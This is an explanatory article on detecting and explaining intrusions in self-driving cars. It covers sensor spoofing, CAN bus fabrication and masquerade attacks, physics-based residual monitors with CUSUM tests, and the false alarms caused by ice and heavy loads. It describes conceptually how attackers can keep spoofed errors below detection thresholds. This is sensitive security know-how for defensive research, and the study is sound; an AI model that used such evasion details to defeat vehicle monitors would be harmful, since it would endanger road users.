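# Detecting and Explaining Intrusions in Self-Driving Cars While They Drive

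## What an on-board monitor watches, and what it must tell apart

A self-driving car's software uses data from cameras and other sensors to steer, brake and accelerate. An on-board monitor is a separate program on the car that checks the sensor data, the software's results and the control commands during the drive, and raises an alarm when something is inconsistent. Early security studies showed that outsiders could remotely take over a car's internal computers, and researchers responded with monitors for the network that connects those computers. They then added monitors for self-driving cars that cross-check the car's motion, its steering and brake motors, and its estimate of its own state, according to *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

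An on-board monitor watches for four kinds of anomaly: motion that is physically impossible for the car, commands that do not suit the road, sensor readings that conflict, and a driving model in an unfamiliar state. The driving model is the software, usually a neural network or a chain of them, that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration.

### From a camera frame to the steering motor

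Suppose a self-driving car is following a slow lorry on a motorway. Perception software finds the lorry in a frame from the forward camera and estimates its distance. Most self-driving cars also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses; radar; a receiver for GPS or another satellite positioning system; and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. Fusion software merges the sensors' data, so an error in one sensor need not cause an error in the combined result.

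*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes the usual next steps. Tracking software follows the lorry from frame to frame, and prediction software extrapolates its movement. Localization software meanwhile computes the car's own position, typically by matching satellite or camera data against a detailed map. Planning comes next, and *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides it into choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre (stay behind the lorry or overtake) and computing a path that is free of collisions and physically possible. A controller converts the path into steering and speed requests. In some designs, called end-to-end, a single neural network replaces perception and planning, often with a separate controller behind it. This gives a monitor fewer intermediate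 results to check and makes errors harder to trace.

The steering request then travels over the CAN bus, the shared in-car network that Bosch released in 1986. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe the bus in *SoK*, a different survey with the same short title. It is a pair of wires on which small computers called electronic control units (ECUs) broadcast messages, each with an identifier and at most 64 bits of data. If two ECUs start to transmit at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first. Normally only one ECU sends a given identifier, but the original standard provides no way to verify who sent a message. The steering ECU reads the request and drives the motor, the car turns slightly, and the camera records the next frame from a new angle.

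### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can act from outside the car, without access to its computers. Stickers on a road sign can make a camera-based detector misread it, timed laser pulses can add points to a lidar scan, and a radio transmitter can imitate satellites and shift the position the receiver computes. Feeding a sensor or network a false but plausible signal is called spoofing. A spoofed sensor signal still has to survive every later processing stage for the attack to work.

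Zhang and colleagues trace how a fake vehicle affects those stages. An attacker spoofing lidar can hardly place a ghost car within five metres of a modern sensor, where it would cause braking directly. A moving ghost at medium range is easier to create. If it persists over several frames, the tracking software accepts it as an object, the prediction software extends its path into the car's way, and the planner brakes hard unnecessarily. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that the survey tabulates, researchers had evaluated only four against fused sensors. Most of this literature therefore shows that a component can fail, which is a weaker result than showing that an attack can make a car leave its lane.

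Attackers can also target the car's software. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) lists tampered neural networks, corrupted fusion code, and hidden programs deep in the operating system that alter steering or braking commands. Altered code can reach the car through a software supplier.

An attacker who controls one ECU can send messages to all the others. Researchers have reached ECUs remotely through smartphone apps and wireless dongles in the diagnostic port, and Wi-Fi, cellular and Bluetooth connections are other routes. Serag and colleagues call the weakest such attacker a "by-the-rules attacker". This attacker's ECU obeys every rule of the bus, but the attacker chooses each message's identifier and data, so a forged steering request is as well-formed as a genuine one.

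Someone with brief physical access can attach a device to the bus, for instance at the diagnostic port during a service or through the wiring behind a headlight. An attacker who controls individual bits, through such a device or through some ordinary ECUs, can corrupt other ECUs' messages during transmission. Each failed transmission adds to the victim's error counter, and an ECU stops communicating once its counter passes 255. Researchers have studied defences against this silencing far less than defences against forgery. Of the 107 papers that contributed defences to the survey, 88 mainly protect the integrity of messages and 5 mainly protect their availability.

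### One reading, four causes

An anomaly is any observation that departs from what the monitor expects, whatever its cause. What counts as an anomaly depends on the monitor's model of normal driving as well as on the car, so a model built from summer drives may treat snow as an anomaly. A fault is an accidental defect in a sensor, computer or program. An intrusion is a deliberate act by an attacker that changes the car's data, software or commands. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data on which engineers trained the driving model, but it may be genuine. These labels overlap because "fault" and "intrusion" name causes, while "anomaly" and "out-of-distribution input" describe a mismatch with earlier data.

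Suppose a monitor reads the car's position, and the reading jumps thirty metres to the left between two updates while the car drives straight ahead.

The car's reported position may have jumped because it just left a tunnel. The receiver lost the satellites inside, and when it found them again at the exit, it first locked on to signals that had bounced off the walls. Nothing is defective and nobody has interfered. The jump is still an anomaly, and if the training data contained no tunnels, it may also be an out-of-distribution input.

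A roadside spoofer can produce the same jump, and that is an intrusion even though every part of the car works as designed. A careful attacker would avoid the jump. Zhang and colleagues describe "carry-off" attacks, in which forged signals gradually overpower the genuine ones and lead the receiver away without a break.

A failing receiver, say one with a damaged antenna, can also report a position thirty metres off, and that is a fault.

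The receiver's reading may also be correct but misused by the software, which perhaps applies the wrong offset at the border between two map tiles. A monitor that reads the receiver directly would then record nothing odd, while a monitor at the output of the localization software would record the thirty-metre jump. The second monitor would record the same numbers whether a programmer made the mistake, which is a fault, or an attacker planted it, which is an intrusion.

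In all four cases the IMU registers no sideways lurch, which is good evidence that the position is wrong but does not show why. *Multi-IF* (2020), a paper on anomaly detection in self-driving systems, mentions earlier work that compared pairs of sensors to detect "transient attacks or faults" in GPS receivers, a phrase that does not separate the two causes. How long the error lasts does not identify the cause either. An attacker needs a sustained error because tracking and fusion software can smooth out a brief glitch, but a broken receiver can also stay broken for the whole drive.

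Other evidence can separate the causes. A map shows whether the road ran through a tunnel. Bezemskij, Loukas and colleagues (2016) note in *Behaviour-based anomaly detection of cyber-physical attacks on a robotic vehicle* that genuine satellite signals reach the ground much weaker than signals from a nearby transmitter. Tsai and colleagues use hash checks, which reveal altered code by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the software files with a trusted one. None of this evidence is conclusive on its own, since a spoofer could, for example, wait at the tunnel exit.

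### From an anomaly to an intrusion

In Tsai and colleagues' definition of a detector, a function *f* compares a sample *s* of driving data with a stored model *M* of normal behaviour and returns a score between 0 and 1. The detector labels the sample abnormal if *f*(*s*, *M*) > *T*, where *T* is the threshold, and normal otherwise. The definition does not include intent, and they write only that an abnormal score "may indicate a potential intrusion".

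By Bayes' rule, the odds of attack against fault, given some evidence, equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under an attack to its probability under a fault. The prior odds are low because attacks are rare. For the thirty-metre jump alone, the ratio may be close to 1, since spoofers and failing receivers both cause jumps. An unusually strong satellite signal has a much higher ratio.

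Bezemskij and colleagues ran into this problem by accident. They had built a small wheeled robot with its own CAN bus, and in one set of runs their monitor raised many alarms although nobody was attacking. They found that vibration from earlier experiments had loosened the screws of a wheel holder. They reasonably counted this in the method's favour, because the monitor had revealed a mechanical defect it had not been set up to detect. But an operator who took every alarm for an attack would have looked for an intruder instead of tightening the screws.

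Security staff on ordinary computer networks also have to work out whether an alert means an attack. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency, defines intrusion detection as a search for "signs of possible incidents". It adds that many incidents are not malicious and that logs can be used to confirm whether an alert is valid. Office network administrators can read the logs afterwards, but a car in traffic may have a second or two to judge an alert.

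### Known attacks or normal behaviour

A monitor can look for attacks in two broad ways. Signature matching compares incoming data with stored patterns of known attacks. It is accurate and raises few false alarms when the attack matches a pattern, as *Multi-IF* notes, but it misses attacks that nobody has recorded. Anomaly detection flags departures from normal behaviour. Experts can define normal behaviour with hand-written rules, or a program can learn it from attack-free drives.

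Vehicle research leans towards learning normal behaviour, and Bezemskij and colleagues explain why. They require the vehicle to detect attacks itself, in real time, and without knowledge of previous attacks. The last requirement rules out signatures of known attacks. A defender of a conventional network may meet millions of variations of the same attack in a year, and can sensibly assume that the next one will resemble the last. Attacks on vehicles are far less common, and their effects depend on the type of vehicle, so there is no comparable collection of examples.

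Their monitor treats each data source, from the compass to the rate of network messages, as a plain stream of numbers. In a learning phase it stores normal ranges for eleven characteristics of every stream, such as the minimum, the maximum and the size of spikes. Some characteristics stray outside their range even in attack-free runs, so a second phase gives each one a weight, which is 1 minus the average number of anomalies it produced across those runs. A characteristic that strayed in four of five runs would get a weight of 0.2, and one that never strayed would get 1. The score is the sum of the weighted anomalies.

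This approach needs an accurate model of normal behaviour, which Tsai and colleagues call challenging to develop. Errors in the model lead to both false alarms and missed attacks. Tsai and colleagues address this by combining a mathematical model of the vehicle with machine learning, which captures variation that the equations leave out. An attacker could also replay data from the same ongoing mission. Bezemskij and colleagues expect this to lower their detection rate, because the replayed values would lie within the normal ranges.

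### Counting alarms

To compare monitors, researchers cut a drive into short time windows and count. The figures below are invented, for 1,000 windows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way (100 windows) | 80 | 20 |
| Normal driving (900 windows) | 45 | 855 |

Recall is the share of real events that raise an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real events, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal windows in which the monitor raises an alarm, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data, so the same monitor would have lower precision if fewer of the windows were attacks. Detection delay is the time from the start of the attack to the first alarm, which the table does not show. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 15 metres during a half-second delay.

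Where an alarm belongs in the table depends on what the monitor is for. InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* defines a false positive as an alarm for legitimate network activity, and by that standard the robot's loose wheel produced false positives. If the monitor were meant to catch any malfunction, the same alarms would belong in the top row.

A table of results covers only one threshold, so researchers often vary the threshold, plot recall against the false alarm rate, and report the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Bezemskij and colleagues report an AUC of 1.0 for packets replayed into the robot's communications, with or without the weights. For a magnet held near the compass, the weights raised the AUC from 0.938 to 1.0. The hardest attack to detect was a rogue node, an extra device on the internal network that captured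 messages and re-sent them many times. Its AUC was 0.406 without the weights, which is worse than chance, and 0.875 with them. The weights came only from attack-free runs, so the gain did not depend on examples of attacks. These results come from one robot in a 28-metre corridor, with few repetitions, so even the perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a car in traffic.

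### Two uses of explanation

Explanations have two easily confused roles in this field, and the first is as an input to detection. Kuznietsov and colleagues, who reviewed 84 publications, describe a monitor for traffic-sign recognition that covers parts of the image in turn and records how the network's output changes, which gives a map of the regions that mattered. The monitor then measures the distance between this map and a stored map for the same type of sign. It treats a large distance as a warning, for instance that the network has labelled something a stop sign based on the wrong pixels. Nobody needs to look at the map, and the relevant measures are recall, false alarm rate and delay.

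In the other role, explanation is an account of an alarm for the people or software that must act on it. One fault-diagnosis system in the review computes how much each input feature contributed to the anomaly result, a score called an attribution. Another combines reports from the car's separate modules into plain-language sentences. Even when the alarm is correct, the explanation can name the wrong signal or be unusable to its recipient, and counting alarms will not reveal either failure. Tests with people might reveal them, but Kuznietsov and colleagues, who searched the literature in September 2023, found no user study among the monitoring methods they reviewed. They also warn against reading importance as causation, since a feature with a high score can often change without affecting the output. For the thirty-metre jump, an attribution might correctly single out the satellite position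 without showing whether the tunnel, the spoofer or the failing receiver was the cause.

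## Motion that does not fit the car's own physics

The thirty-metre jump in the car's reported position was suspicious because no car can move that way. Akowuah and Kong (2021), in *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a physical invariant as a property that always holds for a physical system because its motion obeys physical laws. Their example is a vehicle on a slope with its brakes off. Gravity pulls it downhill, so a satellite receiver that reports a standstill must be wrong.

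An invariant is a relation between measurements that holds whenever the car works normally. For example, any two of speed, steering angle and rate of turning roughly determine the third. A monitor uses this relation to predict a measurement and subtracts the prediction from the sensor's reading. The difference, called the residual, is almost never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and every model of a car is simplified. The monitor therefore needs an accurate prediction and a sensible rule for deciding when residuals are too large.

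Engineers have checked residuals for decades to catch broken equipment. Akowuah and Kong point out that the theory behind these checks deals with random faults. An attacker, however, may choose false values that keep the residual small.

### Predicting the next reading

Many of these monitors use a pair of equations that control engineers call a state-space model:

*x′* = *Ax* + *Bu*

*y* = *Cx* + *Du*

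The state *x* is a list of numbers that describes the vehicle's current motion, such as its position and speed. The input *u* is the command the software sends to the vehicle, such as an acceleration. *x′* is the state one time step later, and *y* is what the sensors should read. Matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how the input changes it, *C* how the state affects the sensor readings, and *D* any immediate effect of the input on the readings, which is often zero.

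*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a monitor for drones and ground vehicles, gives a simple example with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The state is position and speed, and the input is acceleration. The new position is the old position plus 0.1 times the speed, and the new speed is the old speed plus 0.1 times the acceleration. *A* is therefore the matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), and *B* is the column (0, 0.1). Only position is measurable, so *C* is (1, 0). A car at position 0 that travels at 15 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² should be at 1.5 metres one step later, with a speed of 15.2 m/s. If the receiver reports 4 metres, the residual is 2.5 metres.

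In this example the matrices follow from the definitions of speed and acceleration. For a real vehicle they also depend on its mass, tyres and steering, which nobody knows exactly, so engineers estimate the matrices by system identification. They record the inputs and sensor readings of some drives, and a program searches for the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between the model's outputs and the recorded readings.

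Akowuah and Kong call this a grey-box method, because the engineer chooses the form of the equations and only the coefficients come from data. A black-box method learns the whole relation from data, usually with a neural network. Quinonez and colleagues argue for the grey box, writing that a neural network may learn motions the vehicle cannot perform and that its alarms give little help in finding out what went wrong.

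### Control invariants

*Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applies the state-space equations to drones and small wheeled rovers. The input *u* is the autopilot's target, such as a sideways tilt of 30 degrees. The equations therefore describe the vehicle and its controller together, and the team calls them control invariants. False sensor readings, false motor signals and altered controller settings can all disrupt the relation between target and response.

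The team ran each vehicle through 20 randomly generated missions within its normal abilities and recorded the targets, the states and the resulting motion. All quadrotors (drones with four rotors) obey equations of one form, and all rovers obey equations of another, so the team took both forms from textbooks and fitted the equations to the recordings. They assumed that every vehicle had a PID controller, which computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Commercial autopilots are more elaborate, but the team accepted the inaccuracy because they expected attacks to cause much larger errors. On one quadrotor the fit stopped improving after about five missions, and no fit took longer than 40 seconds.

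The check had to run inside the vehicle's control software, but owners of such vehicles often don't have the source code. The team found the control loop by counting function calls. In one drone's software, a function ran 87,658 times while the function that called it ran once, as expected of a loop on a timer. They found the memory addresses of the tilt angle and other variables by matching recorded values to the model's values. They then replaced a few instructions in the loop with a jump to the check, which runs and then returns to the original code.

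On each pass, the check squares the difference between the predicted and measured output, averages the squares over all passes since the current time window began, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Within a window, the model works from its own earlier predictions instead of the measured state, so false readings cannot distort the prediction. At the end of the window, the check starts a new average and the model restarts from the measured state.

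A simplified model may complete a turn slightly later than the real vehicle, which creates a temporary error. To set the window length, the team aligned the two recordings with dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that stretches one sequence to match another, and used the largest lag. They set the threshold to the largest error that had built up within a window during the normal missions. Six of the eleven resulting settings are below.

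| Vehicle and software | Quantity checked | Window (seconds) | Threshold | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS+ quadrotor, ArduCopter | Roll angle | 2.6 | 91.0 | 1.87% |
| IRIS+ quadrotor, PX4 | Roll rate | 4.4 | 6.0 | 1.01% |
| 3DR Solo quadrotor, ArduCopter | Roll angle | 0.5 | 13.5 | 1.31% |
| Self-built quadrotor, ArduCopter | Roll angle | 4.7 | 20.7 | 1.40% |
| Erle-Rover | Steering rate | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.53% |
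| Simulated rover | Steering rate | 1.7 | 1.54 | 0.94% |

Choi and colleagues give their tilt-angle threshold as 91 degrees, but their algorithm averages squared errors, so the threshold corresponds to a steady error of about 9.5 degrees. The settings also do not carry over between vehicles. A model the team fitted to the IRIS+ drone running one autopilot program predicted the same drone's motion poorly when it ran the other program. A carmaker that retuned its steering software in an update would presumably have to fit the model again.

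The team counts each combination of vehicle and software as a separate vehicle, for a total of eleven. Nine fly and two are rovers, one real and one simulated. The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 new normal missions per vehicle. The team then simulated attacks on the sensors, motor signals and controller settings by adding code to the control programs. The monitor detected every attack, on average within 0.2 seconds, and slowed the control program by less than 2.3%. On the real rover, it detected a forged steering signal after 0.1 seconds and a false satellite position after 0.6 seconds.

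These results are good, but the tests were fairly easy. The new missions came from the same generator as the missions that set the thresholds. For that vehicle, twenty missions without a false alarm are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14% per mission. The attacks were also large. One multiplied a controller setting by six, and another shifted the rover's measured heading by 30 degrees.

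Choi and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know at least one of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, its controller settings, or the manoeuvres it is about to make. This assumption is reasonable for a drone on a private mission but weaker for a car, because an attacker can buy the same model and measure it, and can predict some manoeuvres by looking at the road ahead.

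### Kalman filters

Quinonez and colleagues replaced the free-running prediction with a Kalman filter, which corrects its prediction with each new measurement. The size of the correction depends on the Kalman gain, which is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the model predicts a turning rate of 10 degrees per second with a variance of 1, and the gyroscope reads 14 with a variance of 3. The gain is 1/4, so the new estimate is 11. The monitor examines the residual, which is the difference of 4 between the reading and the prediction.

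Corrections keep the model's errors from accumulating, but they also let false readings into the estimate. If the gyroscope keeps reading 14, the estimate can drift towards 14 and the residual shrinks. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) demonstrates this danger in a simulation of cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. The attacker added small errors to the car's speed reading until it reached its maximum. With a Kalman filter as the only protection, the gap between the cars first grew and then shrank almost to zero, which meant a collision. A filter that only smooths the readings therefore cannot replace a test of the residuals.

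### The bicycle model and a worked example

Quinonez and colleagues also changed the vehicle model. Choi's equations are linear, meaning that they only add up multiples of the state and the input, while real vehicles involve products and angles. For a quadrotor SAVIOR uses twelve nonlinear equations of motion. For a car it uses the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one:

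*β* = arctan( *l*ᵣ / (*l*ᵣ + *l*f) · tan *δ* )

*ẋ* = *v* cos(*ψ* + *β*),  *ẏ* = *v* sin(*ψ* + *β*)

*ψ̇* = (*v* / *l*ᵣ) · sin *β*,  *v̇* = *a*

A dot marks a rate of change. The inputs are the steering angle *δ* and the acceleration *a*. The car has position (*x*, *y*), speed *v* and heading *ψ*, and *β* is the angle between its heading and its direction of travel. The distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles are *l*f and *l*ᵣ, which add up to the wheelbase *L*. A gyroscope directly measures the yaw rate *ψ̇*, the rate at which the heading changes. For small steering angles, the yaw rate is very nearly *v* tan *δ* / *L*.

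A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres is travelling at 15 m/s with its front wheels turned by 2 degrees. Its yaw rate should be 15 × tan(2°) / 2.8 = 0.187 radians per second, or about 10.7 degrees per second. If an attacker makes the gyroscope read 14 degrees per second, the residual, which is the difference between the measured and expected yaw rates, is 3.3 degrees per second. The monitor could raise an alarm as soon as the residual reaches this size, but potholes and sensor noise would then trigger it too.

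SAVIOR uses a cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) instead. For each sensor the monitor keeps a score *S*, which starts at zero and changes with every sample:

*S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *b*)

Here *r* is the residual and *b* is an allowance for ordinary error. With an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 10, each attacked sample adds 2.3 to the score, which reaches 11.5 on the fifth sample and triggers the alarm. At ten samples a second, this takes less than half a second. A single jolt with a residual of 6 raises the score to 5, and it falls back to zero over the next five quiet samples.

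The allowance has to exceed the average absolute residual in normal driving, or the score climbs without any attack. If normal noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree per second, that average is about 0.8, so an allowance of 1 is barely enough. A larger allowance lets larger attacks go undetected, because a steady residual below the allowance never adds to the score.

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, lists several other tests. A chi-squared test uses one sample at a time, dividing the squared residual by its normal variance. Suppose the variance is 1 and the threshold is 6.6, which normal noise exceeds about once in a hundred samples. Leaving noise aside, a steady residual of 2 scores 4 every time and never triggers an alarm. The cumulative sum would grow by 1 per sample and pass 10 on the eleventh. A moving-window test also uses past samples, but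 it adds up the residuals of only a fixed number of recent ones.

### SAVIOR against the 2018 method

Choi's method can miss an attack because it resets its sum at the end of each window. Suppose a window holds 30 samples and a gyroscope attack begins at the 21st. Each attacked sample adds 3.3², or about 10.9, to the sum, while the 20 clean samples add almost nothing. The average at the end of the window is 109 / 30, or about 3.6. This is below a threshold of 5, so the method raises no alarm and resets the sum to zero. If the attack stopped there, the method would never detect it, although the cumulative sum would have detected it on the fifth attacked sample.

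Quinonez and colleagues compared the two methods on an Intel drone, in a drone simulator and on a model car that follows a line with its camera. On the drone, their monitor detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%, while their version of the 2018 method needed a rate of about 40% to do the same. The monitor also detected false gyroscope readings sooner. Results on the model car were similar. In one test, an attacker replayed a false camera image that shifted the line by half a metre, and the monitor raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. The monitor used about 2.3% of the car's processor time and 5.4% of the drone's. It also limited the damage from attacks that stay below the alarm threshold better than the older method did.

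The comparison changed the vehicle model and the residual test at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributed. The team also rebuilt the older method with a linear Kalman filter and a 3-second window, whereas Choi and colleagues fitted a window to each vehicle and let the model run without corrections inside it. The 40% figure therefore applies to a modified version of the 2018 method, not the original.

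Wind was a problem for both. Choi and colleagues found small errors in simulated winds of up to 25 m/s and much larger ones at 30 m/s. In the SAVIOR tests, a simulated gust produced a false alarm because the controller was compensating for a force the model did not include. The false alarm disappeared when the team added a wind sensor and included wind in the equations.

### A physics model with a learned correction

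Some disturbances have no sensor of their own, so *AVMON* (Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, 2024) keeps the physics model and trains a neural network to predict its errors. The filter's noise settings are first tuned with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best settings so far. The network then uses sensor readings such as position and orientation to estimate how far off the filter's prediction will be. The monitor subtracts both the prediction and this expected error from the actual reading to get the residual. It raises an alarm based on a change-detection score that gives recent residuals more weight than old ones.

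Most of the gain came in turns. On a closed loop, the untuned filter's position error averaged 1.77 metres and peaked at 8.92 metres. Tuning reduced these errors to 1.06 and 6.46 metres, and the neural network reduced them to 0.16 and 0.49 metres. On a straight track, the untuned filter's average error was only 0.08 metres, so there was little to correct. A monitor tested only on straight tracks can therefore look far better than it is.

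Abdo and colleagues tested AVMON on a remote-controlled model car, in the driving simulator CARLA, and on a drone's flight computer connected to a simulated drone. When they added false offsets to a ground vehicle's position, AVMON detected offsets below one metre, while SAVIOR detected only those above five. SAVIOR would therefore miss an offset of three or four metres, which can put a car in the next lane. In the drone missions, AVMON raised its alarms 0.6 seconds earlier than SAVIOR on average. AVMON used about 4% of the available computing time on the model car and 10% on the drone.

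The reported false alarm rates deserve some caution because each team found that its own monitor was nearly perfect and that the previous one raised false alarms in roughly a third of normal cases. Quinonez and colleagues reported that SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with fewer than 2% false alarms. When Abdo and colleagues tested SAVIOR on their own drone missions, it needed a false alarm rate above 30% to match their monitor, AVMON, which stayed below 1%. The missions and attacks differed, so the two results do not contradict each other, but an independent comparison would be more reliable than either.

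Unlike the equations, the learned correction works well only in conditions similar to its training data, and Abdo and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy may drop in completely new ones. It also takes sensor readings as input, and an attacker may control some of them.

### Ice, heavy loads, worn tyres and sudden turns

All of these monitors rely on the fitted model still describing the car on the day of the drive. *Physics constrained learning of stochastic characteristics* (2025) lists what can make a bicycle model wrong in a Kalman filter: the car's mass, its resistance to rotation, and the cornering stiffness of its tyres. Cornering stiffness is the sideways force a tyre produces per unit of slip, and it varies with the load on the tyre. The calculations below show roughly how much such errors matter, using rounded values for a mid-sized car and the same allowance of 1 and threshold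 of 10.

On ice the tyres can give the car a sideways acceleration of perhaps 1 m/s². At 15 m/s this limits the yaw rate to about 3.8 degrees per second, although the steering angle would normally produce 10.7. The residual is about 7 degrees per second, and the score passes 10 on the second sample, sooner than in the attack. As with the robot's loose wheel, there is a real problem but no attack.

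A heavy load is harder to recognise. The bicycle model above assumes that the tyres do not slip at all. A standard formula for steady turning allows for slip:

*ψ̇* = *vδ* / (*L* + *Kv*²), with *K* = (*m* / *L*) · (*l*ᵣ / *C*f − *l*f / *C*ᵣ)

Here *m* is the mass, and *C*f and *C*ᵣ are the cornering stiffnesses of the front and rear axles. A 1,500 kg car with its centre of gravity 1.3 metres behind the front axle and a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per radian at each axle turns at 9.9 degrees per second instead of 10.7, and the residual of 0.8 stays within the allowance. Adding 400 kg directly above the rear axle moves the centre of gravity back by about 30 centimetres, and the formula then gives 14.0 degrees per second, the same reading the attacker produced. Tyres become stiffer under load, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, a car with a full boot can produce part of the same residual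 as a spoofed gyroscope, and it will do so in every bend.

A worn tyre affects this check less. Its radius is about 2% smaller than a new tyre's, so the wheels turn faster and the speed sensor reads 15.3 m/s when the car travels at 15 m/s. The predicted yaw rate rises by only 0.2 degrees per second. But a monitor that adds up the distance driven and compares it with the satellite position would be 18 metres off after a minute.

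A sudden change of manoeuvre can cause a false alarm even if every coefficient is right. If the front wheels turned to 2 degrees instantly, the car would take a moment to follow. With a lag of 0.15 seconds (the time in which the gap shrinks by about two thirds), the residual would be 10.7 on the first sample and 5.5 on the second, and the score would reach 14.2. Real steering is more gradual, and a model whose state includes the yaw rate can predict the lag, which is a reason to use full state equations instead of the short formula. To avoid such false alarms, Choi and colleagues measured the lag before they chose a window.

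The simplest remedy is a larger allowance, but that makes attacks harder to detect. An allowance of 4 would prevent the alarm for the loaded car, but also the alarm for the attacker's reading of 14. Choi and colleagues suggest a separate model for each typical payload and thresholds that adapt to the environment, but they tested neither. A car could estimate its mass from how strongly it accelerates for a given motor torque, but an attacker who can falsify the acceleration reading could also influence the estimate.

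### Evidence from full-size cars

Very little of this evidence comes from full-size cars. Choi and colleagues used one real rover, Quinonez and colleagues used a model car, and Abdo and colleagues used a remote-controlled car and a simulator. Model cars carry no passengers or luggage and are rarely driven on ice or worn tyres, so the tests lacked most of the conditions that upset the worked example.

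Much of the more recent work on ground vehicles deals with spoofed satellite navigation signals. *GPS-IDS* (Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues, 2024) combines a bicycle model that includes forces with a model of satellite navigation, and trains a classifier on features of the car's behaviour over time. The data came from a self-driving test vehicle and simulated city traffic.

*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) uses recordings from a real car's CAN bus, so its data are closer to ordinary driving. A neural network predicts how far the car has moved from the pedal position, steering angle, speed, brake pressure and yaw rate, and the monitor compares the result with the satellite position. The threshold is the largest difference between the two in the recordings. The training and test data total 120,000 samples. If the researchers kept the original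 rate of 100 samples per second, that is 20 minutes of driving, probably too little to cover conditions such as snow or towing a trailer. They simulated the attacks on the recordings, so the car never reacted to a false position as it would in a real attack.

Two papers from 2026 criticise how such monitors use their residuals. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* finds that earlier detectors for self-driving cars mainly rely on thresholds for the predicted shift, checks for particular manoeuvres, or classifiers for particular tasks. (GNSS is the general name for satellite positioning systems such as GPS.) *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* adds that monitors commonly use the size of the residual without separately considering how fast it changes and whether that change is speeding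 up. A false position that drifts 10 centimetres per second is only half a metre off after five seconds. An error of that size is easy to mistake for an ordinary one, but its steady growth in one direction is more suspicious.

Even with a perfect model of the car, the monitor would miss one kind of attack, because the model predicts how the car responds to its inputs, not whether those inputs are sensible. If an attacker forges the steering request and the monitor uses that request as its input, the car turns exactly as the model predicts, and the residual stays near zero while the car leaves its lane.

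## Control commands that do not fit the network or the road

To catch a forged steering request, a monitor has to examine the request itself, by checking whether the message reached the CAN bus in the usual way or whether the requested angle suits the road ahead. The bus is the easier place to start because a monitor can record all its traffic from one connection.

*Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (Cho and Shin, 2016) describes three kinds of attack on this traffic. In a fabrication attack, a compromised ECU sends forged messages under another ECU's identifier while the genuine messages continue. In a suspension attack, the attacker silences an ECU. In a masquerade attack, the attacker silences the genuine sender and uses another ECU to send forged messages with the same identifier at the same rate. Researchers who remotely stopped a Jeep Cherokee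 on a motorway had to use a masquerade attack to apply the brakes through its collision-prevention system, because that system switched itself off when they tried a fabrication attack.

### Timing, entropy and clocks

Most CAN messages are sent at regular intervals. If the steering message normally arrives every 20 milliseconds and an attacker adds a forged copy of each, the average gap drops to 10 milliseconds. If the attacker silences the sender, the gap keeps growing. A monitor that stores the normal interval for each message identifier can therefore catch fabrication and suspension.

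Entropy gives a single number for the whole bus. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Road Context-aware Intrusion Detection System for Autonomous Cars*, cite earlier work by Müter and Asaj, who found that CAN traffic is more regular than ordinary network traffic and so has low entropy. One common version of the measure is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of each identifier among the messages in a time window. Four identifiers with equal shares give 2 bits. If an attacker sends one of them as often as all the normal traffic together, its share rises to 62.5%, the others fall to 12.5% each, and the entropy drops to 1.55 bits. Jiang and colleagues write that injected or missing messages should raise the entropy. In this example it falls, so a monitor should react to a shift in either direction. A few forged messages are hard to detect this way, because one extra message in a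 hundred changes the figure by less than 0.001 bits.

A masquerade changes neither the intervals nor the shares. Cho and Shin designed their monitor, CIDS, to detect it from the sender's clock. Each ECU times its messages with its own quartz crystal, which runs slightly fast or slow. Engineers measure this error, called clock skew, in parts per million, or microseconds per second. CAN messages carry no timestamps, so CIDS estimates the skew from their arrival times. For every 20 messages with the same identifier, it calculates when they should have arrived and averages the differences from the actual times. The running total of these averages grows along a nearly straight line, whose slope is the skew.

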